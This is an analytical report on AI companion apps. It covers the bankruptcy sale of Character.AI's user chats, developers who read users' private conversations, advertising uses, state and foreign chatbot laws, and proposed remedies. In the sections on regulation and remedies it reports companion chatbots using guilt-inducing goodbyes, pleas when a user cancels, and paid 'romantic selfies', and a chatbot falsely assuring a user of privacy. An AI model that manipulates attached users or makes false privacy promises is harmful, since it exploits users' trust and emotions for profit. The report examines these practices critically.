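Advertising is the use most likely to make long conversations profitable. Character.AI told the court that it doesn't share chat content for advertising. The anoni.net community, citing PPC Land, notes that this statement covers only sharing. A company could read the conversations itself and use them to choose ads without sending any of the text to advertisers. There is no evidence that Character.AI did this, but its statement doesn't rule it out.

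Meta personalizes ads on its apps partly by what people discuss with its chatbot, Meta AI. It announced the practice in October 2025, to begin that December, and said it would leave out subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. It isn't clear that these exclusions cover a breakup or a lonely weekend. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence of companies targeting users with ads when they feel low, but a provider that already matches ads to conversations could do so without collecting more data.

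A company's current data practices also offer limited reassurance, since most of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited could change their terms without notice. An attached user may share secrets under one set of rules. If the rules later get worse, the provider already has those secrets and controls a character she doesn't want to lose.

### Small developers who read the chats

The developer of a small companion app may be able to read users' private conversations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes a review of dozens of companion and roleplay platforms and interviews with four developers. One of them, Noé Campo, built the companion site Seewa AI in three weeks. The site told users that "All conversations are encrypted" and that what happened with their companion stayed between the two of them. Neither claim was true.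 Campo could open any conversation, and he showed the reporters how on a video call. He said it was "scary how much people trust websites".

Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, also read many users' chat logs and found them "quite disturbing". Rudolf Fancsiki runs a roleplay app from Romania, and he and his wife read the content it flags. Their access is harder to criticize, because somebody has to review flagged content for an app to catch abuse. Seewa's false promise is worse than the access, because people decide what to confide partly based on who they think will read it.

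Campo also used the conversations commercially. If a user hadn't replied for several days, an automated system sent an email that referred to their last chat, such as the sample message "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" An online shop can also send reminders about items left in a basket, but it lacks these personal details, and customers wouldn't believe that it missed them. Of the practices described so far, this one most directly combines a user's data with their attachment to the companion.

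Seewa was not yet profitable, with nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue. Subscriptions were $12.49 or $24.99 a month, so it had between four and eight paying customers. The Bureau doesn't say how many people came back after getting an email. The four developers who were willing to talk to reporters may not be typical, although they had little reason to make up stories that reflect so badly on them.

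OpenCharacter had 100,000 users, by Luong's count. Luong has since sold it to an undisclosed buyer, and it isn't known whether the sale included the chat logs. The sale of a small private company attracts little attention, whereas Character.AI had to sell its platform before a judge.

### The rule for selling personal data in bankruptcy

Section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of customers' personal data only if the company's privacy policy, on the day it filed for bankruptcy, prohibited giving personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties. The company can still sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy, but a sale that conflicts with it requires a consumer privacy ombudsman and the court's approval after notice and a hearing.

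On the court's order, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints a disinterested person as ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman advises the court on how the sale would help or harm consumers' privacy and on less harmful alternatives, but the judge decides whether to approve the sale. The judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would violate other laws, so opponents of the sale can invoke state privacy laws.

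A company avoids this procedure if its policy on the filing date doesn't prohibit transfers. The definition of personally identifiable information lists details such as a name, address, email address and phone number, but doesn't mention conversations. Yet removing the names from months of detailed chats may not conceal who wrote them, according to Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

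### How Character.AI's chats came up for sale

Character.AI's privacy policy probably already allowed it to disclose information in a sale before the company updated the policy on July 1, 2026. The anoni.net community found an archived version, dated August 2025, that said the company "may disclose certain information" in a merger or sale of assets. The July update may have widened that permission, and its timing makes it look like preparation for a sale. The US Trustee pointed out in an October 27 filing that the company was "actively seeking to sell its assets" when it updated the policy, a little over three months before it filed for bankruptcy.

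The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, a record of earlier versions, and a record of how the company had told users about changes. The filing also quoted the chatbot telling a user, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay". According to Jones, two consumer groups testing a therapist character got a similar promise. The company probably didn't write these lines, and a generated reply isn't a privacy policy, but a user confiding in a character is much more likely to rely on its answer than to look up the clause on business transfers.

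The company replied the same day that its policy permitted the transfer, so the law didn't require an ombudsman. It added that it was short of cash and couldn't support a much longer process, but would agree to one in appropriate circumstances. At a hearing on October 30, the judge encouraged, but did not require, the company to consider an ombudsman.

By November 18, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice, says the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, to review any sale involving accounts, chats or the platform's operations. She must report to the court before any assets change hands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

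Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale. They wanted any buyer to honor users' existing opt-outs, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The company's draft sale contract in early November included none of their nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

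### The $10 million opening bid

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in Delaware the previous day, as the opening bidder (or "stalking horse") for its platform. The opening bid sets a minimum that others have to beat. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports a bid of $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities, with a $350,000 fee to compensate the bidder for going first if Character.AI sold the platform to someone else.

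The signed contract gave users very little protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order letting the data move without anyone's further consent and shielding the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitment in the contract about privacy or safety after that.

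By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and Washington, D.C. In their objection, the attorneys general said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users had written as children. They also quoted the company's policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." As they read the contract, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honor deletion requests.

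Both sides could thus find support in the same policy, in which the company promised not to sell personal information but reserved the right to disclose it when selling its business. A lawyer may see no contradiction, because selling a company differs from selling a list of customers, but few users are likely to have seen the difference.

Saubestre told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented. The states feared that the contract left the buyer free of that policy from the start. The court's sale order could settle the disagreement. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy more bleakly, as a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations".

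### What the court has approved

As of December 5, 2026, the court had approved the sale process but not the sale. On November 4 it set the auction rules and accepted Disney as opening bidder for a separate set of assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Later that month it ordered the ombudsman's appointment. On November 24 it accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder for the platform, on the condition that Character.AI name the investor behind the bidder. Character.AI had tried to keep the investor's identity confidential, Harrison Dupré reports, but then named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

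Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with the bid of over $32 million described earlier. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete it around December 31. If the deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and users' information will move with it so they can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. This point is reasonable, because a court order that excluded all conversations from the sale would protect users' privacy but leave the new owner running characters with no record of their past chats with users.

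Excluding under-18 users' accounts from the sale meets part of the states' demand. However, a 19-year-old with an adult account may have written most of its chats at 16, and a teenager who gave a false age may count as an adult. The sale also includes the AI models. If the company trained them on teenagers' conversations, excluding the accounts doesn't remove what the models learned.

KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) explains that Disney's separate $20 million license excludes users' data and chats. Adding the two bids would therefore overstate what anyone paid for a business that includes the chats.

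### What the bids say about the price of a chat

The opening bid comes to about 48 cents for each of the 21 million US accounts, but other ways of dividing the money give very different figures.

| Bid | Accounts | Price per account |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid, $10 million in cash | 21 million US accounts | 48 cents |
| Opening bid, $10 million in cash | 163 million current and past users | 6 cents |
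| Winning bid, $24.7 million in cash | 18.9 million US accounts, without minors | $1.31 |
| Winning bid, $32 million in total | 18.9 million US accounts, without minors | $1.69 |

None of these figures is the price of the conversations alone, because the buyer also gets the brand, the app, the AI models, the platform's paying subscribers and, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026), the accounts with advertising networks. An investor could have bid $10 million for the subscribers and planned to delete every old chat that nobody wanted.

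The chats could also be worth more than the opening bid. The platform's losses, its legal risks and uncertainty about whether the buyer could legally use the data would lower any offer. The price more than doubled at auction even though the sale no longer included the minors' accounts, so the opening bid was evidently a poor guide to the value of the whole platform, let alone the chats.

Smalley reports that Google has offered $10 million for employee data from the bankrupt airline Spirit to use in training models. Workplace records differ too much from companion chats for this figure to indicate what the chats would sell for, but the offer shows that a company may pay millions for personal data without wanting the business that collected it.

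### Did attachment cause the disclosure?

Character.AI obtained intimate data, but this is evidence that attachment gives the company leverage only if users disclosed the data because they were attached. People also confide in doctors, search engines and strangers. Someone may tell a therapist character about self-harm because it is free and available at 3 a.m., and because her mother is unlikely to find out.

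Data from Seewa AI offer a small clue that people may share intimate material without first forming a bond with a chatbot. The site had handled only about 5,000 messages from its nearly 400 users, or roughly 13 each, yet about a third of the photos people uploaded were tagged "intimate". A few heavy users may account for many of these, but most of the others had barely had time to form a bond. The experiments described earlier also suggest this, since the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's warmth.

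False assurances of privacy may matter more than attachment at this early stage. A user who believes that nobody can read her messages will write things she would otherwise leave out, whether or not she loves the character. She would probably have written less if Seewa had told her that Campo could read her messages. A provider can profit from this deception even if the user feels no attachment.

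Attachment probably matters more once the provider has the data. It gives a user a reason to keep adding to the record and makes it harder for her to withdraw when the terms change. Suppose two Character.AI users read about the sale and both dislike the idea of an investment firm owning their chats. One uses the app for fantasy stories, so she deletes her account. The other has spoken to the same character every night for two years, so she stays and accepts the new owner's terms to avoid losing the character. Her attachment gives the owner leverage over her data.

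No one has published figures on how often this happens. Some attached users refuse, like the one described earlier who left a companion rather than hand over identity documents. But handing over a new document takes a deliberate act, whereas an attached Character.AI user could let two years of chats pass to a new owner by doing nothing.

### Why deletion doesn't help someone who wants to stay

Privacy laws in the EU, California and elsewhere let people ask a company to delete their personal data. This helps a user who has finished with a companion, if the company complies and hasn't already passed on copies. It helps much less if she wants to keep the companion, because its memory consists largely of the data she would be deleting. She has to choose between protecting her privacy and keeping the shared history, and both matter more as she confides more.

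She could delete only the most sensitive conversations, if the app allows it, but the character may then forget what mattered most to her. She could also copy everything and rebuild the companion on another service before deleting the original. If a company owns that service, she will have given the same record to a second provider. Running a model on her own computer avoids this, though users have described practical difficulties.

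A right to refuse particular uses would help more, because an attached user could keep her chat history while refusing its use for training and targeted advertising. The states' demand that any buyer honor existing opt-outs would preserve such choices after a sale, but it does little for American users who apparently never had a training opt-out.

Saubestre suggests that customers should at least have to opt into the sale of their data. This would protect many users, since their data would not be transferred unless they agreed. But an attached user may agree even if she distrusts the buyer, because once the old company stops running the app, refusing the transfer means losing her companion. Saubestre also warns that a new owner could offer people incentives to accept weaker privacy terms. For an attached user, keeping her companion might be incentive enough.

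When a companion app is sold, binding limits on the buyer would protect users better than asking them for consent again. A court could, for example, let the buyer take over the chats so that the companions keep working, but forbid it to resell the chats or use them for advertising. Users would not have to give up their privacy to keep their companions.

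## What regulators have alleged, found and required

A bankruptcy judge can set conditions only for the company in court, while regulators and legislatures can set rules for every provider. So far, no regulator or court appears to have found that a provider used a customer's attachment to charge her more. The legal record on AI companions is mostly accusations, and the clearest finding against a provider concerns data protection.

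Legal documents carry very different weight as evidence. Anyone can send a complaint to a regulator, but a fine normally follows an investigation in which the company could defend itself.

| Kind of record | Closest example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' complaint | Request that US regulators investigate Replika, January 2025 | The practice happened at least once, if the examples are genuine |
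| Official inquiry | US questions to seven companies, September 2025 | The regulator thinks the subject is worth studying |
| Government lawsuit | Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | The state's lawyers think they can prove violations |
| Settlement | Families' lawsuits against Character.AI, January 2026 | Both sides preferred a deal to a trial |
| Regulator's finding | Italy's €5 million fine on Luka, April 2025 | In the regulator's judgment, the company broke the rules named in the decision |

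### From complaint to fine

In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth-led groups, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of deceptive marketing and of designing the app to encourage emotional dependence. The blurred "romantic selfies" described earlier come from this complaint. It is the document in the table most directly about money, because it shows a companion turning a romantic exchange into a sales pitch. But campaigners chose the examples, which can't show how many people paid after seeing one. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against Luka.

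The FTC opened a wider inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to answer questions about their companion chatbots, with a focus on children and teenagers. It asked how they "monetize user engagement", how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm, and how they use or share what people say in conversations.

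The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing. The answers could still be useful, since the companies may have tested which messages keep people chatting or subscribed. The FTC doesn't seem to have published any results yet. Its similar study of social media and video services took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024.

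Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders on January 8, 2026. The suit mainly concerns children's exposure to sexual content, self-harm and other dangers, but some allegations are about emotional bonds. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that the product leads users into "divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", that its humanlike design provokes emotional responses "in order to manipulate user behavior", and that the company collects chats, ages and usage data partly for "monetization". The complaint also notes that the $9.99 subscription includes expanded memory.

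Kentucky alleges a bond, intimate disclosures and a paid tier with better memory, which are most of the parts of a claim about leverage. To prove leverage, it would also have to show that people paid or disclosed more because of the bond.

Coleman draws on earlier lawsuits by families, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. According to his family's complaint, Sewell paid for the monthly subscription and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His case is much more relevant to safety than to pricing, since he paid the standard price.

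Some of the background figures in Kentucky's complaint also need checking. Coleman cites a press report that users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting on Character.AI. He also cites 20 million monthly users, which works out to about 100 minutes a month each. The company's chief executive later swore that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. The two figures are a year apart and may count different things, but the gap seems too large for timing alone to explain.

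A bankruptcy like Character.AI's doesn't normally stop a state from pursuing a case like this, but it limits the state's ability to collect any money it wins. Pennsylvania also sued the company, in May 2026, but Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's case is about a character posing as a licensed psychiatrist.

Because the families' cases settled, no court decided whether Character.AI had deliberately cultivated the teenagers' attachment. The settlements don't establish whether it did, since companies settle both strong and weak cases, usually without admitting anything. A settlement can also keep internal documents out of public view that a trial might have revealed.

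In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. In April 2025, it fined the company €5 million, roughly a fifth of Replika's estimated annual revenue.

The Garante found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and that its privacy policy was inadequate. It also found that Luka had no effective age checks, although the company said it excluded minors. In 2023 the Garante had warned that an app meant to influence people's moods could pose greater risks to children and emotionally fragile users. But it fined Luka for the data protection violations, and made no finding that the company had manipulated attached users or overcharged them.

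### What subscription law covers

Companion apps that sell subscriptions must follow the same rules as other online sellers. The main US statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). In one of its cases, the FTC says the law requires a company to clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

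In its 2026 case against Genesis Tech, the FTC sued 15 companies and eight people behind a range of subscription products, including fitness apps, PDF editors and Nebula, which sells horoscopes and psychic chats. The agency says five product lines brought in nearly $250 million worldwide between early 2023 and mid-2025. According to the complaint, the companies advertised products as free or cheap, hid the recurring charges in small print, billed people for things they hadn't agreed to buy and made canceling difficult. A federal court temporarily halted the operation but hasn't yet decided whether the allegations are true.

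PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that turned into $45 a month, and personality quizzes that ended at a credit card form. The quizzes are relevant to companions because they get customers to put in effort before they see the real price. In an analysis published by Mondaq, the law firm Davis+Gilbert warns that a clear disclosure at the point of payment may not be enough if earlier messages suggested a much lower price. By that reasoning, a companion app that promised free romance and revealed the subscription only after a week of flirting could face legal action even if its payment page was clear.

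The same law does little to stop a companion from asking its user to stay. Suppose an app states its price clearly, gets proper consent and lets people cancel in two taps. When a user mentions canceling, the character writes that it will be lonely without her, and she feels guilty about canceling. The company has probably still met all three of ROSCA's requirements.

Someone who subscribed through Apple or Google can cancel in the phone's settings without telling the character. This helps them avoid a last-minute plea, but not pleas during ordinary conversation, and it doesn't make the loss less painful.

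The FTC's broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices, might cover what a companion says. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A chatbot's claim that it will cry when the user leaves may well qualify, but the provider could reply that its customers know they are talking to software.

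To prove unfairness, the FTC would need to show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. It wouldn't need to show that the company made a false statement. The farewell experiments described earlier would provide limited support, because the pleas delayed people by a minute or two at most and the participants weren't paying customers. Records of subscribers who started to cancel, read a plea and then paid for another six months would be much stronger evidence.

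Regulators have considered limiting companies' attempts to talk customers out of canceling. In 2023 the FTC proposed requiring companies to ask canceling customers whether they wanted to hear an offer or a reason to stay before presenting one. It dropped this requirement from its final Negative Option Rule in 2024. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 2025, though *Free Trial. Auto Renewal. Federal Lawsuit*, a post on the law blog Advertising Law Updates, notes that the FTC has kept enforcing ROSCA. The FTC has since drafted a notice that could start a new rulemaking. A rule like the 2023 proposal would suit AI companions well if it counted the character's messages as part of the company's sales effort.

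### Laws written for companions

By June 2026, 11 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026). Most of the rules that cover all users concern telling people that they are talking to AI and responding to signs of self-harm, while the limits on manipulation generally protect only minors. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill.

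California's law, one of the earliest on AI companions, does almost nothing to limit the power providers gain from users' attachment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires providers to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Providers must also send users they know are minors a notice at least every three hours that "reminds the user to take a break". The law has no rule against making users feel guilty for leaving, pressuring them to buy or charging for intimacy. Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

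The law may well apply to general assistants. It exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity, and people use ChatGPT for much more. But to count as a companion, a bot must also be able to sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says it may be hard to tell when repeated interactions count as "sustained".

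New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, takes a similar approach. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires providers to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires them to remind users at least every three hours that they are "not communicating with a human". Both protections also apply to adults. The reminder probably does little to weaken a provider's power over users, because someone can know that a companion is software and still dread losing it.

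The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law's examples include asking a user for gifts or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" and simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, cut back or delete an account. It also covers statements meant to discourage breaks and messages prompting the user to return for companionship.

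Washington bars companions from presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship, but only for minors. The clause covers a companion's sales pitch more clearly than it covers the paywall itself. For example, if an app erased a companion's memories whenever a user stopped paying, the wording could forbid the companion from truthfully warning the user while leaving the company free to erase the memories.

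The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) contains nearly the same list. A technique counts only if someone intended it to extend the interaction, and intent could be hard to prove when a language model produces a needy reply by itself. Connecticut's law applies when a company has "reason to believe" that a user is under 18, whereas Washington's applies if the company knows that a user is under 18 or directs the product at minors. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* says that companies in Washington have no duty to find out a user's age.

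New York went further in a second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a chatbot from telling a minor that it has a personal relationship with them, flattering them or making "emotional appeals". The chatbot also can't use personal matters that the minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before, so a character could no longer ask a 15-year-old on Thursday about Monday's exam. This removes the shared history that makes one companion hard to replace with another.

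| Law | Distress when a user leaves | Purchases to keep the relationship | Who these limits protect | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | No rule | No rule | – | Injured users |
| New York, 2025 | No rule | No rule | – | Attorney general |
| Washington, 2026 | Restricted | Restricted | Known minors and users of products directed at minors | Attorney general and injured users |
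| Connecticut, 2026 | Restricted if intended to extend use | Restricted if intended to extend use | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 | Covered by the ban on emotional appeals | Covered if the request is an emotional appeal | Minors, and adults until the company has checked their age | Attorney general |

The limits in the last three rows take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody knows yet how well they work. They also would not cover most customers, since about nine in ten of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to people the company treated as adults.

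A different part of Connecticut's act comes closest of any US provision to addressing hold-up of adults. Since October 2026, companies selling AI subscriptions there have had to tell customers whether they have "discretion to limit or eliminate the consumer's access" to any function or to reduce its quality, and to disclose certain changes at renewal. The rule covers adults and applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. Under this rule, a Replika subscriber in 2023 would have learned before paying that Luka could remove romance. But the rule doesn't protect free users, stop a company from making such a change, or require a warning just before it happens.

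The EU's AI Act also protects adults. It prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, "causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". This is close to the definition of leverage, but the act's threshold is high because the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An extra $5 a month probably wouldn't qualify, but months of spending that left someone unable to pay the rent might. The act separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness or attachment, so a regulator would have to fit them into one of these categories.

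China's rules on humanlike AI deal with emotional dependence more directly. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from using "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. It also required an easy way to leave emotional companionship services, reminders after two hours of continuous use, advance notice before a provider withdrew a feature, and separate consent to train models on users' conversations. These provisions covered adults as well as children. If enforced, they would address several kinds of leverage, but some Chinese providers withdrew companions when the final rules came into force.

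### Objections to regulating the bond

In the US, the strongest legal challenge to these laws may rest on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions restricts what a company's product may say to teenagers. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so states can't assume that courts will uphold a restriction on content because it is meant to protect children.

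Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer family's case declined to hold at that early stage that they did, and the case later settled. Kentucky argues that Character.AI is responsible for its chatbots' words because they come from the company's own system. If courts agree, providers would find it harder to blame someone else for a manipulative reply, but the replies might also look more like the company's own speech.

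A narrow rule about purchases would be easier to defend. US governments have more power to regulate commercial speech than other speech, and they can ban misleading advertising outright. A character that asks for money to continue a relationship is selling something, even during a romantic scene. A state could forbid that request without deciding how affectionate the character may be.

Companies also complain that the rules are too unclear to follow. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, asks for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* makes a similar point about Connecticut's act, which doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

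This criticism is fair for some parts of the laws, since reasonable people will disagree about when praise becomes "excessive". But a tester can send a companion 200 goodbyes and count the guilt-inducing replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Counting requests for gifts would be just as easy. The first version of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required companies to prohibit manipulative techniques, while the final law requires "reasonable measures" to do so. No company can predict everything a language model will write, and the softer wording allows for that, but it also gives companies more room to argue about what is reasonable.

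Adults may object that the government has no business managing their relationships. IAPP's *A view from DC* says that bills like these in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Some people interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that their companions had helped them through trauma, and a ban on romance or memory would take away what they valued.

A law can protect adults from sales pressure without banning the relationship. If Washington extended its rule on purchases, and no others, to adults, a woman could still marry her companion in a roleplay and buy it a necklace, but the companion couldn't tell her that the marriage depended on the necklace. US rules already give grieving families similar protection. A family may choose an expensive coffin, but the funeral home must give them an itemized price list.

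Rules for minors can also burden adults. Under New York's 2026 law, a company must check that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features, and it can't just take the user's word. Some companion users have already left services rather than show identity documents or scan their faces. New York tries to limit this by requiring at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. Companies must also delete the information after the check, with limited exceptions.

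The loss of existing companions is harder to solve. A teenager who has talked to the same character for a year may find on January 1 that it no longer retains any personal details. A gradual change would be kinder, but it would prolong practices that lawmakers consider dangerous. Lawmakers could treat new and existing relationships differently, for instance by banning sales pressure immediately and allowing a few months to phase out memory. New York's law has no such transition for existing relationships, although companies have had about two months since the signing to prepare.

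### Which remedies would reduce leverage

Neutral cancellation would be the easiest remedy to add. When a user asks to cancel, the provider would have to show a plain confirmation, and the character couldn't plead, sulk or offer a secret to make her stay. This would remove the pressure the app adds at the last moment, but the user would still miss her companion. If the character's plea added $12 of guilt to the $60 of grief in the earlier example, banning the plea would lower the most she would pay by $1 a month over a year.

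The rule would need to cover more than the final screen, because a companion can discourage a user from leaving weeks before she looks for the cancel button. It should also allow an ordinary goodbye. Many people in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to say farewell to their AI, and a character that went silent then might make the loss worse.

Portability could reduce a provider's power over price much more. If users could take their conversations, the character's description and its saved memories to a rival, they would have less to lose by switching. In the earlier example, a good copy elsewhere lowers the maximum price the original provider can charge from $15 to $11. But exporting doesn't help a user who believes that only the original is really her companion.

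Existing law only partly helps users move a companion to another service. EU data protection law gives people a right to receive, in a form that other services can read, the personal data they have provided to a company. This should cover a user's own messages, but perhaps not the character's replies or the hidden instructions that define its personality, which may be what a rival needs most to reproduce the character. A useful portability rule for companions would have to include them, at least when the user created the character. Providers would reasonably object to handing over their models, which are expensive to build, so a complete copy is unlikely.

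Advance notice makes portability more useful. Someone who learns in March that her companion will disappear in June can save her conversations and try other services. If she can't export the conversations, the notice only gives her time to prepare for the loss. A provider could also use notice to sell subscriptions, by announcing that a feature is moving to the paid tier and offering attached users a discount if they subscribe right away.

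Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, a company can make significant changes during a contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. If a change makes the service noticeably worse, the customer can generally end the contract within 30 days and get back anything she paid in advance for the remaining period. The company can avoid this by letting her keep the old version at no extra cost, much as Luka did when it restored romantic companions to earlier users. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money.

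A right to a refund would have given Replika's annual and lifetime subscribers something to bargain with in 2023, because it would have made the change immediately expensive for Luka. But anyone who wanted the companion more than the money would still have had little choice.

Britain limits price increases for loyal customers more directly. Since January 2022, its home and car insurers haven't been allowed to quote an existing customer a higher renewal price than they would offer an equivalent new one. A similar rule for companion apps would stop providers from charging a user more because she had become attached. It wouldn't affect gifts, and providers could still put romance or memory in a more expensive plan. Nobody has yet shown that companion apps set prices by attachment, and audits have found none that do. For now, requiring providers to disclose personalized pricing would be more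 proportionate.

The states objecting to Character.AI's sale have sought some limits on what a buyer can do with old chats. Such limits would reduce leverage over data rather than price. New York's 2026 law also lets the attorney general ask a court to order a company that breaks the rules for minors to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. That would take away some of the benefit of getting a child to disclose too much, which a fine alone might not do.

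US regulators can already act when a company breaks a clear privacy promise. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had shared sensitive customer information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. A companion app provider that falsely claims its chats are encrypted could face a similar case. An honest but permissive privacy policy is harder to challenge, so attached users need limits on how providers use their data as well as accurate disclosures.

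Restricting how providers use data could lead them to charge for more features. Advertising provided almost half of Character.AI's revenue in August 2026, and a provider that earned less from it might put more features behind a paywall. A user who would never pay could then lose her companion because of a rule meant to protect her privacy. A narrower rule could allow advertising but forbid providers to target it using intimate conversations, which would preserve some of the income that keeps free companions available.
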